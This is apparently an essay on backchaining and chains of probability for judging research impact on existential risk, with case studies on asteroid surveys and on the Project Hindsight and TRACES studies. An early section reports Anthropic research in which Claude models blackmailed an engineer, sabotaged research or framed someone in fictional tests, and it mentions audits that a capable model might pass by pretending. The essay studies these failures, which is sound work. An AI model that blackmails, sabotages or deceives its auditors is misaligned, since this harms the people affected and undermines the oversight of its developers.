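# Backchaining and the limits of direct causal analysis when judging research impact on long-term risk

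## What it means to trace research to a risk, and to plan backwards

Backchaining is planning backwards from a desired outcome. The planner works out what would have to come before that outcome, then what would have to come before that, until they reach an action they could take now. Forward reasoning starts from what someone has or can already do and works out what it could lead to. People who fund or carry out research on long-term risks to humanity use both methods to choose projects and to judge finished ones. When they judge a finished project, they usually ask how it reduces the risk. An answer that follows a short chain of causes from the research to a lower risk is a direct causal analysis.

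The risks discussed here are existential, meaning that they threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid that killed everyone would count, and so would a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors' descendants rebuilt. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys the rival definitions and discusses, among other things, whether to define the loss as one of potential or of expected value. Two funders could therefore agree on every step of a causal chain from research to an outcome and still disagree about how much that outcome matters.

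### One result, two directions

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (May 2026) reported an attempt to stop the company's AI model, Claude, from misbehaving in three fictional tests. The tests give the model a goal, some software tools and an opportunity to pursue the goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across the three tests. Training it on about 10,000 imitations of the tests, in which the model always refused to misbehave, reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a human user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. The rate fell to about zero, and the model also did better on a broader automated audit.

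How does that reduce existential risk? Reasoning forward, one might write down five steps.

1. The improvement holds in situations unlike the tests.
2. It survives the further training that later, more capable models go through.
3. The companies that build the most capable models adopt the method.
4. A model with a real opportunity to do catastrophic harm holds back because of it.
5. Nothing else brings about the same catastrophe.

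There is less evidence for the later steps. The audit provides evidence on step 1. For step 2, Kutasov and colleagues trained differently prepared versions of a small model with reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the versions that began better behaved than the others stayed that way. Step 3 has happened at one company. There is no evidence yet for steps 4 and 5. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, says that models are not yet capable enough for a failure like blackmail to pose a catastrophic risk. It adds that the company's audits cannot rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

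Backchaining starts with a desired outcome and works back to something people could do now. Suppose we want no AI system ever to take control from humanity permanently. One way to secure this is for developers to be able to tell, before they release a system, whether it would try. They would need audits that a capable system cannot pass by pretending. To develop those, somebody has to find out how today's audits fail, and a researcher could start on that this week. (The activist Aaron Swartz illustrated the same procedure with a cut in the US defence budget.) Someone reasoning forward from the training result would probably scale up the training instead of working on auditing, where Anthropic admits to a gap. Other backward chains from the same outcome would lead to different work, for example on an international agreement not to build such systems at all.

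### Direct and diffuse effects

A theory of impact, or theory of change, states how a piece of work should lead to a good outcome. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wrote 15 questions to help AI researchers produce one for each paper. They answered the questions for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which trains an image classifier on pictures an attacker has altered to fool it. Their theory of impact is roughly that people will give a powerful AI system a measurable objective in place of what they really want, and the system will search for flaws in that objective, much as an attacker searches for pictures that fool a classifier. Methods that make classifiers harder to fool might then, with adaptation, make objectives harder to exploit.

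The questionnaire asks about direct and diffuse effects separately. Hendrycks and Mazeika listed the gaming of faulty objectives under direct effects and safety culture, among other things, under diffuse effects, since the paper had given its field a metric to work on. A diffuse effect works through many weak, interacting factors, so nobody can credit any single outcome to it. It acts on contributing factors, which are conditions that change how likely an outcome is without being its single cause. For example, an exhausted night shift at a chemical plant makes leaks more likely, but an investigator may never be able to attribute a particular leak to it. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that demanding a direct link from every paper wrongly excludes work on such factors.

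Their "direct effect" is a looser notion than direct impact, which means impact through a simple, short and nearly deterministic causal chain. Replacing a cracked seal in a laboratory that stores a lethal virus has direct impact. The adversarial training paper targets a definite danger, but many uncertain steps lie between it and averting a catastrophe. The same is true of *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), a paper on using AI for prediction that includes a completed questionnaire. Under direct effects, it lists manipulative AI systems and the erosion of people's ability to reason about the world. Under diffuse effects, it lists a lower risk of the kind of conflict that would speed up the making of AI weapons. Neither entry is linked to human survival by a short causal chain. A funder can learn from an entry under "direct" which danger the work targets, but not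 how likely the work is to reduce it.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. If two laboratories are developing the same vaccine and one finishes a month before the other, its counterfactual impact is one month of earlier vaccination, no matter how good the vaccine is. Hendrycks and Mazeika include a version of this specific to AI in their questionnaire. They ask whether a system could ever far outdo humans at the task, because a future AI with human-level ability might make today's work on it obsolete.

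### Multiplying the steps

These ideas fit into a formula. For a chain of n steps,

expected risk reduction = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × … × P(n given all earlier steps) × R − B

Here P(1) is the probability that the first step succeeds if the work goes ahead, and each later term is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps have succeeded. R is the reduction in risk if the whole chain succeeds, and B is the expected reduction that would have happened without the work.

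To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose each of the five steps in the Claude example has a 50% probability. The chain then succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, which is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If success would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, R is two percentage points, and multiplying it by the chain's probability gives 0.0625 of a point. If there was a 1% chance that another group would have completed the same chain, B is 0.02 of a point, which leaves 0.0425. If the catastrophe is extinction, with about eight billion people alive, that comes to an expected 3.4 million lives, so a small product does not by itself show that a project is a poor one.

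The 3% estimate is also fragile because it counts only one path. Suppose the research could also lower the risk by giving regulators a standard to enforce, and that this second path has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the two paths are independent and either is enough, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 15%.

Correlation between the steps changes the answer by about as much. Suppose AI systems either take on values readily, which gives every step an 80% chance of success, or do not, which gives every step a 20% chance, and we consider the two cases equally likely. Each step on its own still has a 50% chance. But success at step 1 is evidence for the favourable case, which raises the chance of step 2 to 68%, and if the first four steps succeed, the chance of step 5 is close to 80%. The five-step path now succeeds about 16% of the time.

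| Assumptions (every step 50% when taken alone) | Chance that at least one path succeeds |
|---|---|
| One path of five independent steps | 3% |
| The same, plus a second path of three independent steps | 15% |
| One path of five steps that share a cause | 16% |
| Both paths, all eight steps sharing that cause | 34% |

The answer rises more than tenfold from the top row to the bottom one, although the estimates for the individual steps stay the same. The shared cause makes the second path a worse backup, because the two paths tend to fail together. Two independent paths with the same chances would reach 38%.

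### Two opposite errors

People are bad at this kind of sum without help and err in both directions. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The average estimates were 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion followed by a suspension. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because every case of invasion and suspension is also a case of suspension. Students made the same mistake about a flood that would drown more than a thousand people, giving 2.2% for a flood anywhere in North America and 3.1% for one caused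 by an earthquake in California.

The conjunction fallacy is the judgement that two things together are likelier than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman thought that a hypothetical cause was especially likely to produce it, because people naturally ask how likely the effect is given the cause, and then let that higher probability raise their estimate of the pair. A theory of impact is a chain of hypothetical causes, each making the next seem reasonable. Adding a detail can make the theory more convincing, even though each added requirement can only lower its probability. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that judging probability by scenarios favours a plan's success, which needs a sequence of likely steps, over its failure, which can happen in many individually unlikely ways.

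Breaking the question into parts helps somewhat. In another of their problems, 65% of respondents thought that men over 55 who had had a heart attack were a larger share of the population than all men who had had one. When the experimenters first asked what share of men were over 55, the error rate fell to 31%. This is a reason to write out the steps and estimate the probability of each. But doing so can lead to what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, underestimates the probability of each, and multiplies them to get a very low overall probability.

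The standard example comes from Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which implies less than a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump was through four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of getting through the other two, while prediction markets gave him 75%. Grindley's *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right* reports that Silver later wrote that he and his colleagues "didn't just get unlucky". One surprising winner does not refute a forecast of 2%, and Arbital allows that a low figure may have been reasonable in August. The clearer error is in the later stages, where Silver's 50% estimates did not account for how much stronger a candidate would be after winning the early contests.

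Arbital attributes this error to several habits. Forecasters use the plain probability of a late stage where they need the conditional one, and even those who know to use the conditional one find it hard to imagine how much an early success would change their minds. They treat a stage as required when the outcome can happen without it, as with Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, which never took place. They also avoid extreme probabilities. If an event with a true probability of 90% is divided into ten required steps, each step needs a conditional probability of about 99%. A cautious forecaster who won't go above 90% for any step ends up at about 35% for the whole.

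Yudkowsky's advice to give up the method seems too strong. If every step is required and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, their product is the correct answer. The errors come from the inputs, and a careful author can at least say whether they make the result too high or too low. Carlsmith did so in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which breaks the case for catastrophe from AI into a series of premises and assigns a probability to each. His overall estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 was above 10%. He warned that the result may depend too much on how many premises one chooses, and that the probabilities his premises give are lower bounds, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false.

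The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, which people can make when they add up alternatives. If something could happen in ten independent ways, each with a true probability of 1%, the chance of at least one is just under 10%. Someone who gives each a modest-seeming 5% will get about 40%. So a funder should examine a long list of ways a project might help as carefully as a long list of things that all have to go right.

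### Paths that branch and skip

A causal diagram can help settle the factual question of whether a stage is required. Aird, writing for Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies existential risk, built a series of diagrams for this purpose. The basic one has six boxes in a row: someone develops hazardous information, such as a method for making a new pathogen; the information spreads; someone uses it; a harmful event follows; civilization collapses; and the collapse leads to existential catastrophe.

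Aird then adds arrows that skip boxes. Military scientists might release a pathogen they developed themselves, without the information needing to spread. A pathogen might escape from the laboratory by accident, without anyone using it deliberately. And a harmful event might be severe enough to cause extinction directly, without a period of collapse first. A fuller version adds causes from outside this chain, including natural events and other human actions, such as a nuclear war in which new technology played no special part.

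The skipping arrows matter because each type of protective work acts on a particular arrow. Norms against publishing dangerous findings limit the spread of information but don't prevent laboratory accidents. Seed banks help a society recover from collapse, so a theory of impact for them can be sound at every step and still cover only the routes to the outcome that pass through a collapse.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, divides an extinction into three phases: a disaster begins, it reaches global scale, and it reaches everyone. The corresponding layers of defence are prevention, response and resilience. A 2021 blog post, *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, expresses the model as a product of three conditional probabilities. If each is 10%, the product is 0.1%, and halving any one of them halves the risk. But if disasters that kill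 everyone at once add a further 0.1%, work that halves the last of the three probabilities removes only a quarter of the total risk, even though it still halves the risk from disasters that pass through all three phases.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar allowance for AI by splitting the probability of an existential outcome into a part that involves a specified catastrophe and a part that does not. The second part could include a gradual, permanent loss of human power.

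Aird lists several things the diagrams were not designed to capture, including slow catastrophes, interactions between risks, and feedback, such as a smaller disaster making people more careful about later research. These omissions matter most for diffuse effects, such as a change in safety culture, which would affect nearly every arrow at once. A diagram of separate arrows has no obvious place to show such a change.

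### An outcome nobody can observe twice

Forecasters can learn from the errors described above when they regularly find out what happened. Silver learned the outcome within a year, and there will be more primaries to forecast. Researchers testing a vaccine can compare infections in two groups. Neither kind of check is available for existential catastrophe. If one happens, nobody will be left to correct the estimate, or the survivors will no longer be able to use the correction. The absence of one so far is weak evidence, because only people in a world that has survived can consult the record. And nobody can run a trial that gives a research programme to half of a large number of civilizations and withholds it from the other half.

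The last links of a chain therefore rest on judgement, and a different judgement can change the conclusion. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that must keep the monthly chance of catastrophe from AI under a fixed limit and finish its most advanced system within 30 months. In the scenario, that system starts out about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. This takes about 17 months if the company puts all its computing power into safety and the research is as productive as Gan assumes. At half that productivity it takes about 34 months, and the company cannot meet both requirements. The assumed productivity comes from a forecasting group's judgements because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured the effect of safety research in units of hazard.

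People can measure only the early part of a chain, such as test scores, near misses, or whether a company adopts a method. These measures are proxies, which stand in for a goal nobody can measure yet. The rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's fictional tests is a proxy, and it has already proved misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company had trained on imitations of the tests, reached a blackmail rate near zero. But according to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved in situations far from its training much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

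## Asteroid surveys: a chain that can be followed

Research on asteroid impacts avoids much of this difficulty. Astronomers can count the asteroids that come near the Earth, calculate their paths about a century ahead and estimate how often one hits, even though nobody has seen an impact destroy a civilization. The people involved also wrote down their reasons at most stages, so readers can follow the chain from a geological discovery in 1980, through reports to the US Congress and two national survey goals, to a large catalogue of asteroids. The last link, a spacecraft that changed an asteroid's motion in 2022, is more weakly connected to the rest.

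### From a rock layer to a law

Platinum metals such as iridium are scarce in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites. *Extraterrestrial Cause for Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* (Alvarez, Alvarez and Asaro, 1980) reported an excess of iridium in rock that formed about 65 million years ago, when the dinosaurs died out. It concluded that a large asteroid had struck the Earth and thrown up enough dust to stop plants from growing.

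NASA held a workshop on impacts the following year. In 1989 an asteroid passed close to the Earth, and the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics recommended further study to a House committee. In 1990 the committee directed NASA to run two workshops, one on finding such objects and one on deflecting or destroying them. *The Spaceguard Survey* (Morrison 1992) reported the results of the first. It dated serious scientific attention to the hazard from the 1980 paper, and proposed a network of telescopes to find asteroids more than 1 km across.

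In 1994, Congress asked NASA how to complete a survey of near-Earth objects within ten years. A committee led by the geologist Eugene Shoemaker responded in 1995, but NASA "effectively rejected" the committee's recommendations, according to Morrison (2000) in *Spaceguard Survey of Near Earth Asteroids*. In May 1998, however, a NASA official told Congress that the agency would find 90% of near-Earth objects larger than 1 km within ten years. Chapman (1998), in *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan*, identifies this as the goal in Shoemaker's report.

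Anyone could check progress towards it. In 2000 the astronomer Alan Harris calculated from the rate of discovery that the survey would not reach 90% until about 2015. The search went faster than he projected, and the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) found that NASA was close to the goal by 2009.

A NASA team had meanwhile studied objects under 1 km, which could devastate a region without causing a global disaster. In 2005 Congress set a second goal of finding 90% of objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. The law is in the U.S. Code under *National and Commercial Space Programs*. Its first stated reason is that many scientists believe an asteroid or comet killed the dinosaurs, so the 1980 hypothesis appeared in federal law within 25 years.

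The same law, as recorded in the U.S. Code, required NASA to analyse ways of diverting an object on course for Earth. NASA tried one in 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of a larger asteroid. Congress had asked for a study of the options, not a test flight, so the documentary link between DART and the surveys is weaker than the links between the surveys themselves.

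### What the catalogue does to the numbers

Suppose an asteroid over 1 km wide hits the Earth once every 500,000 years on average. The chance of an impact in any given century is then 0.02%. If astronomers have found 95% of these asteroids and none is on course to hit, only the undiscovered 5% could still hit, and the chance falls to 0.001%.

The current figures are close to these. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) estimates one such impact about every 640,000 years, or a 0.016% chance per century. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 discovered asteroids over 1 km and estimates that 50 remain undiscovered. About 95% have therefore been found, and the remaining chance, from undiscovered asteroids, is 0.016% × 50/924, or about 0.0008% per century.

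| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Chance of impact per century | Share found | Chance per century from those not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 640,000 years | 0.016% | 95% | 0.0008% |
| Over 140 m | 20,000 years | 0.5% | 45% | 0.28% |

The last column assumes that no known asteroid will hit this century and that an undiscovered one is as likely to hit as a known one. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to accept the second assumption. Estimates of the impact rate have stayed broadly similar since the 1950s despite thousands of discoveries, which suggests that the undiscovered objects have much the same orbits as the known ones.

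The share found is uncertain. Astronomers infer most sizes from brightness, and a dark asteroid can be larger than it seems. Nesvorný and colleagues estimate that there are 830 ± 60 near-Earth asteroids over 1 km, but NASA already lists more than 830 as discovered. If the true share were 90%, the remaining chance of an impact would roughly double. The table also leaves out comets from the outer solar system, which might give two years' warning or less.

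An impact could also fall short of an existential catastrophe. An asteroid of about 1 km could disturb the climate worldwide by filling the stratosphere with dust, but it probably wouldn't kill everyone. Asteroids over 10 km, the size of the one that probably killed the dinosaurs, hit far less often. *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids* (Nesvorný and Roig, 2017) estimates one impact every one to two billion years, a probability of at most 0.00001% a century. It counts two near-Earth asteroids of that size, Eros and Ganymed, which astronomers discovered in 1898 and 1924, long before NASA had a survey goal.

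### Knowing more and being safer

Nugent and colleagues remark that one could regard part of the impact probability as "retired", because no known object has a meaningful chance of hitting. Our estimate has changed, though the asteroids are on the same paths as before. The 1992 workshop confused a change in the estimate with a change in the hazard itself when it said that a survey could reduce the hazard by at least 75%. It argued that a survey would reveal, with at least 75% confidence, whether anything was on course to hit.

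Imagine a civilization with good telescopes and no rockets. It completes its catalogue, finds nothing on course and lowers its estimate from 0.016% to 0.0008%, exactly as we did. Had it found something, it could have moved people and stored food, but the asteroid would still have hit. The lower estimate is useful, since it lets people spend their money on other dangers. The world becomes safer only to the extent that someone would find a dangerous object in time and deflect it:

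risk reduction = P(object on course) × P(found in time, given that it is on course) × P(deflected, given that it is found in time) × P(existential catastrophe, given an impact)

This is the chain formula from the previous section with the terms filled in, before subtracting what would have happened anyway. If the first term is 0.016%, the second is 95%, and we make up values of 50% for deflection and 10% for the chance that an impact would be an existential catastrophe, the product is about 0.0008% a century. That is a fair value for the whole programme before any surveying has been done. Once astronomers have found and cleared 95% of the objects, the first term falls to a twentieth of its original value, and further work on asteroids of this size can prevent only about a twentieth as much. A funder who still uses 0.016% to value a new telescope is crediting it with a reduction in uncertainty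 that earlier surveys already achieved.

Deflection is the least tested part of the product. DART changed the speed of Dimorphos, which is about 150 metres across, by 2.6 millimetres per second. The same change in an asteroid's speed around the Sun would shift its position by about 250 km a year, so moving it by the radius of the Earth would take roughly 25 years. An asteroid 1 km across has about 300 times the mass of Dimorphos if the density is the same, and would need about 300 times the momentum to change its speed by the same amount. No deflection spacecraft is ready to launch. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that space officials say humanity currently has no way to deflect the undiscovered asteroids that could destroy cities.

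### 2024 YR4 and the next telescope

Asteroid 2024 YR4 tested the earlier links in the chain. Astronomers discovered it in December 2024. It was roughly 60 metres across and seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. NASA's estimate of that chance passed 1% in late January 2025, peaked at about 3% in mid-February, and fell below 0.01% before the end of February.

The estimated chance of an asteroid impact normally rises as observations improve, then falls almost to zero. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day of a potential impact form a line 1.3 million km long, all equally likely, and the line crosses the Earth, which is about 13,000 km wide. The chance of a hit is 1%. Further observations shorten the line to 400,000 km with the Earth still on it, and the chance rises to about 3%. More observations then shorten the line until it no longer crosses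 the Earth, and the chance falls almost to zero. The danger itself did not change during this time, because nobody had altered the asteroid's path.

Finding and tracking the asteroid worked well, and there would have been almost eight years to respond. But astronomers first saw it two days after its closest approach to the Earth. Ground telescopes cannot search close to the Sun, and NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, partly to fill that gap. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* explains that NEO Surveyor will detect asteroids by their heat instead of reflected sunlight, which also makes dark ones easier to find.

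The link from research to this telescope is unusually well documented. In 2022 Congress recorded in law that NASA had missed the goal set in 2005, cited a 2019 National Academies report that recommended an infrared space telescope, and ordered NASA to continue developing one. Congress asked for it to be ready to launch by March 2026 or as soon as practicable after that. The planned launch date is now September 2027, and NASA (2026) reported in late October that development was continuing. Grav, Mainzer and Masiero (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, expected the catalogue of asteroids over 140 metres to grow from about 38% complete to about 76% by the end of the five-year survey. On that forecast, NASA will still be short of 90% in 2032.

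### Why people can follow this chain

Five conditions make the tracing possible.

- Scientists understand the physics. They can calculate where most known asteroids will be in a century, and roughly what a push of a given strength will do.
- The hazard consists of objects that astronomers can count, which gives "95% found" a definite meaning.
- Researchers can measure the rate of impacts, and different methods give similar answers. Nugent and colleagues had students simulate five million objects, of which three hit the Earth in 150 years. Their resulting rate for asteroids over 140 metres is about twice that of Nesvorný and colleagues.
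- Few actors have to cooperate. One legislature set the goals, one agency leads the search, and a single mission might be enough to deflect a small asteroid.
- There is no adversary. An asteroid does not change course because someone has built a telescope.

Nobody could have filled in the table above without countable objects and a measured rate. If the risk involved an adversary, figures that were right one year could be wrong the next.

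### Did the research move Congress?

The chain is much easier to follow in hindsight than it would have been in advance. According to EBSCO's history of the discovery, Walter Alvarez began with an entirely different problem, the magnetism of Italian rocks. A funder judging that project by direct causal analysis in the 1970s would have found no path from it to planetary defence.

The science was also probably not enough to produce the political decisions. The astronomer Fletcher Watson published an estimate of the impact rate in 1941, but no government set up a survey in response. Morrison (2002) told Congress in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* that ten years earlier there had been very little support for dealing with the hazard outside the House committee he was addressing. The 1994 request came in the week that comet fragments were hitting Jupiter. NASA turned down Shoemaker's recommendations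 in 1995 but adopted the same goal in 1998, around the time of several television documentaries and a false alarm over an asteroid. The goal was the same both times, which suggests that NASA changed its decision because of publicity and politics.

The second goal has a similar history. At a 2002 hearing, NASA's head of space science called a survey of smaller objects premature. The House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005) justified the bill partly by citing press accounts of asteroids passing close to the Earth. A U.S. House of Representatives document for the 2002 hearing attributes some of that attention to close encounters with asteroids that the existing survey had discovered. The first survey therefore helped create the demand for the second, and counting the asteroids it found would not have revealed this effect.

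The research seems to have determined what Congress and NASA aimed for, including the 1 km threshold, while events in the sky and in the news had more influence on when they acted. That makes the 1980 paper a contributing factor in the decision. The 2005 goal was set in law, but the National Academies noted that Congress had provided no specific funding for it, and NASA missed it.

### Could someone misuse deflection?

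Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. The work has been close to weapons research from early on. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States developed its first nuclear weapons, hosted the second workshop requested by Congress in January 1992, according to NASA's *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception Workshop*.

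Because the natural risk is so low, even a slight chance of misuse matters. The risk from undiscovered asteroids over 1 km is about 0.0008% a century. If the ability to deflect such asteroids added a 0.001% chance per century that somebody would aim one at the Earth, it would add more risk than it could remove from asteroids of this size. The real chance is probably much lower. An attacker would need an asteroid that already passes close by, years of undisturbed work and very precise steering, and other countries' astronomers would notice the change of orbit. A state capable of all this would have quicker weapons. But these are judgements about people, and asteroid surveys cannot measure how often someone would try. Waiting to build a deflection craft until astronomers find a dangerous object would limit the opportunity for misuse, but would use up some of the warning time.

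Asteroid monitoring may also reduce a danger that the impact figures omit. A 1993 workshop statement, *The Collision of an Asteroid or Comet with the Earth*, warned that a government could mistake a small asteroid exploding in the atmosphere for a nuclear attack at a time of international tension. At the 2002 hearing, Air Force general Simon Worden said military sensors detected such explosions about once a month, and he proposed a system for notifying other countries quickly. The benefit is much harder to calculate than an orbit because it would depend on how officials behave when frightened during a crisis.

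## Weapons, drugs and basic science: tracing outcomes back to research

The path from Italian rocks to an asteroid survey is a single example, and someone could have picked it because it makes a good story. Since the 1960s, several groups have tried to trace innovations back to research systematically. They take a set of finished innovations, such as missiles or medicines, identify the research behind each one, and count how much of it had a practical goal and how much was done out of curiosity. The US government paid for the first two large studies, and their results were almost opposite.

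### Twenty weapon systems

By the mid-1960s the US Defense Department had spent about $10 billion on research since the war, and it wanted to know what it had got for the money. In Project Hindsight, teams of military and civilian specialists examined 20 weapon systems and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, a cargo aircraft, two sea mines and a night-vision scope. According to the final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), the organisers wanted most of the main categories of weapon and, where possible, systems with an older equivalent for comparison. They did not look for systems that seemed to use a lot of new science.

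Each team searched its system for knowledge that the older equivalent had not used. The investigators asked the design engineers where an idea had come from, then questioned the people those engineers named, and continued until they reached the originator. They had about three months per system. The organisers worked backwards because scientists are seldom aware of many of the eventual uses of their work, and a study that began with the scientists would have missed those uses.

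The teams counted "events", each of which was a new idea together with the work that first tested whether it was feasible. One example was the demonstration that a satellite's orbit can be determined from a single pass, using the shift in frequency of its radio signal. The teams documented 710 events and thought a more thorough search would have found two or three times as many. They classified 91% as technology and 9% as science. According to a summary published in 1967, 0.3% came from undirected science, which would be about two events. Undirected science meant research that was not part of a larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission.

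Hardly any event accounted for much of an improvement on its own. The new howitzer depended on five to seven events, and the step from Minuteman I to Minuteman II depended on about 50. The investigators gave every event equal weight, arguing that a transistor would have been little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other components had still been large and leaky and the power had come from lead batteries.

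Equal weighting is reasonable within one weapon, but it shows how hard it is to assign credit. If all 50 advances were essential to Minuteman II, removing any one would have lost the whole improvement. Each would then deserve full credit, and the credit would add up to 50 times the improvement. Giving each advance 2% makes the total correct, but 2% is not the counterfactual impact of any of them. Equal weighting also undervalues advances that contribute to many systems, as the transistor did. The investigators acknowledged that such an advance must be worth more than one that contributed to a single system.

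### The National Science Foundation's reply

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the basic research in American universities, and Hindsight's early results were bad news for it. It commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science), published in 1968, covered five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramic materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas).

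The researchers followed some of these histories back to the 1850s. Their account of ferrites begins with work on crystal chemistry in 1895. It passes through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, often with gaps of many years, and ends in the early 1950s, when computer makers first used ferrites commercially. Across the five innovations, about 70% of the events were "non-mission" research, which the researchers defined as work motivated by the search for knowledge without special regard for its application.

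In 1976 the physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a similar study of medicine in *Science*. They took the ten advances in heart and lung medicine that specialists considered most important and traced the discoveries that had led to each. About 41% of the papers they judged essential reported work that had not been aimed at any clinical problem. That result, too, remained in dispute for decades. *Comroe and Dripps revisited* (Smith, 1987) re-examined the study in the *British Medical Journal*. In 2010 Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal research, was still answering a critic of the study with *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"*.

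### Why similar methods disagreed

The best-known explanation is that the two studies looked back over different lengths of time. Hindsight concentrated on the years from 1945 to 1963, though its teams accepted a few scientific events from as early as 1935. If a weapon's predecessor had already used a technology, the teams traced that technology back only to when the predecessor was developed. TRACES had no such limit. Its results include the share of events that had already taken place 30, 20 and 10 years before each innovation, so readers can work out what its researchers would have found with a shorter window.

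| Years looked back | Non-mission events found | Mission-oriented events found | Non-mission share of the events found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 38% | 48% |
| 20 | 30% | 62% | 53% |
| 30 | 70% | 78% | 68% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The last column counts all the other events as mission-oriented. Some of them were development work, which tends to come late, so the true figures for the shorter windows are probably lower. If all the other events fell within the last 20 years, the non-mission share for that window would be 41%.

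A 20-year window therefore lowers the TRACES figure from 70% to between 41% and 53%. This large drop comes from the researchers' choice of how far back to trace. But even the reduced figure is far above anything in Hindsight, so the window cannot fully explain the gap between the two studies.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from different definitions. TRACES counted research as mission-oriented if its purpose was to develop information for a specific application, and a separate team classified the events for each innovation. Hindsight's investigators used a stricter scheme and classified as technology many events that a TRACES team might have called non-mission. About 30% of their technological events were general work on things like transistors, alloys and rocket propellants, not aimed at a particular weapon. Counting those and all the scientific events as non-mission raises Hindsight's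 non-mission share to about 36%, not far below the adjusted figure for TRACES.

This is a generous reading, and Hindsight's investigators would have objected that the people improving transistors knew well what the armed forces needed. But the exercise shows that the result depends heavily on whether "having a mission" means wanting to build a particular device or just knowing what kind of device would be useful.

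The two studies also began with different kinds of innovation. Most of Hindsight's systems were improved versions of something the armed forces already had, and the teams counted only what was new since the earlier version. The investigators noted that if they had counted every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law, the total would have far exceeded the number of recent events. TRACES chose things that had not existed before and stopped counting once each was in use, which left out later engineering improvements. Comparing a 1966 military radio with one from 1916 would have made Hindsight's approach somewhat more like that of TRACES. The project's leaders considered a comparison of that kind and thought it possible but much harder, because nearly every part had changed.

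All these choices suited the sponsors. The Defense Department's study found that the department had directly funded 85% of the events behind its weapons, and the NSF's study found that innovation depends on the kind of research the NSF pays for. The NSF and the White House's science office also lobbied openly, raising concerns about the treatment of basic research when a draft of Hindsight's first report circulated in 1966. The draft had said that recent undirected science contributed very little. The Defense Department changed this to say that recent science had contributed most when it was "oriented".

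I don't think bias in the counting explains much, at least in Hindsight. Two teams separately investigated the same torpedo. One found almost 40% more events than the other, but its list included about 90% of the other team's events, and the two lists gave much the same breakdown by funder, performer and cost. The sponsors' interests more likely affected the earlier decisions about what to study and how far back to go. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that nobody could draw a valid conclusion from Hindsight about the long-term value of undirected research, since many of the important events happened before the study period.

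### Choosing a window

If the window is short enough, nearly all the credit goes to the engineers who finished the product, and if it is long enough, much of it goes to Newton, so neither window is the correct one. For a funder, the useful window is the time from now until the results are needed.

Hindsight's teams found that directed basic research took a median of nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. In TRACES, 85% of the non-mission events took place more than ten years before the innovation. If these lags are typical and a funder expects a danger to arrive in about ten years, most undirected research that begins now will be too late to help, even if TRACES was right about where innovations come from. A funder concerned about the whole next century has much less reason to prefer directed work.

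Hindsight's figures for the lag between research and use are probably too short, because the study looked back only about 20 years and could not have found longer delays. It also measured only research that somebody eventually used.

### Only the winners

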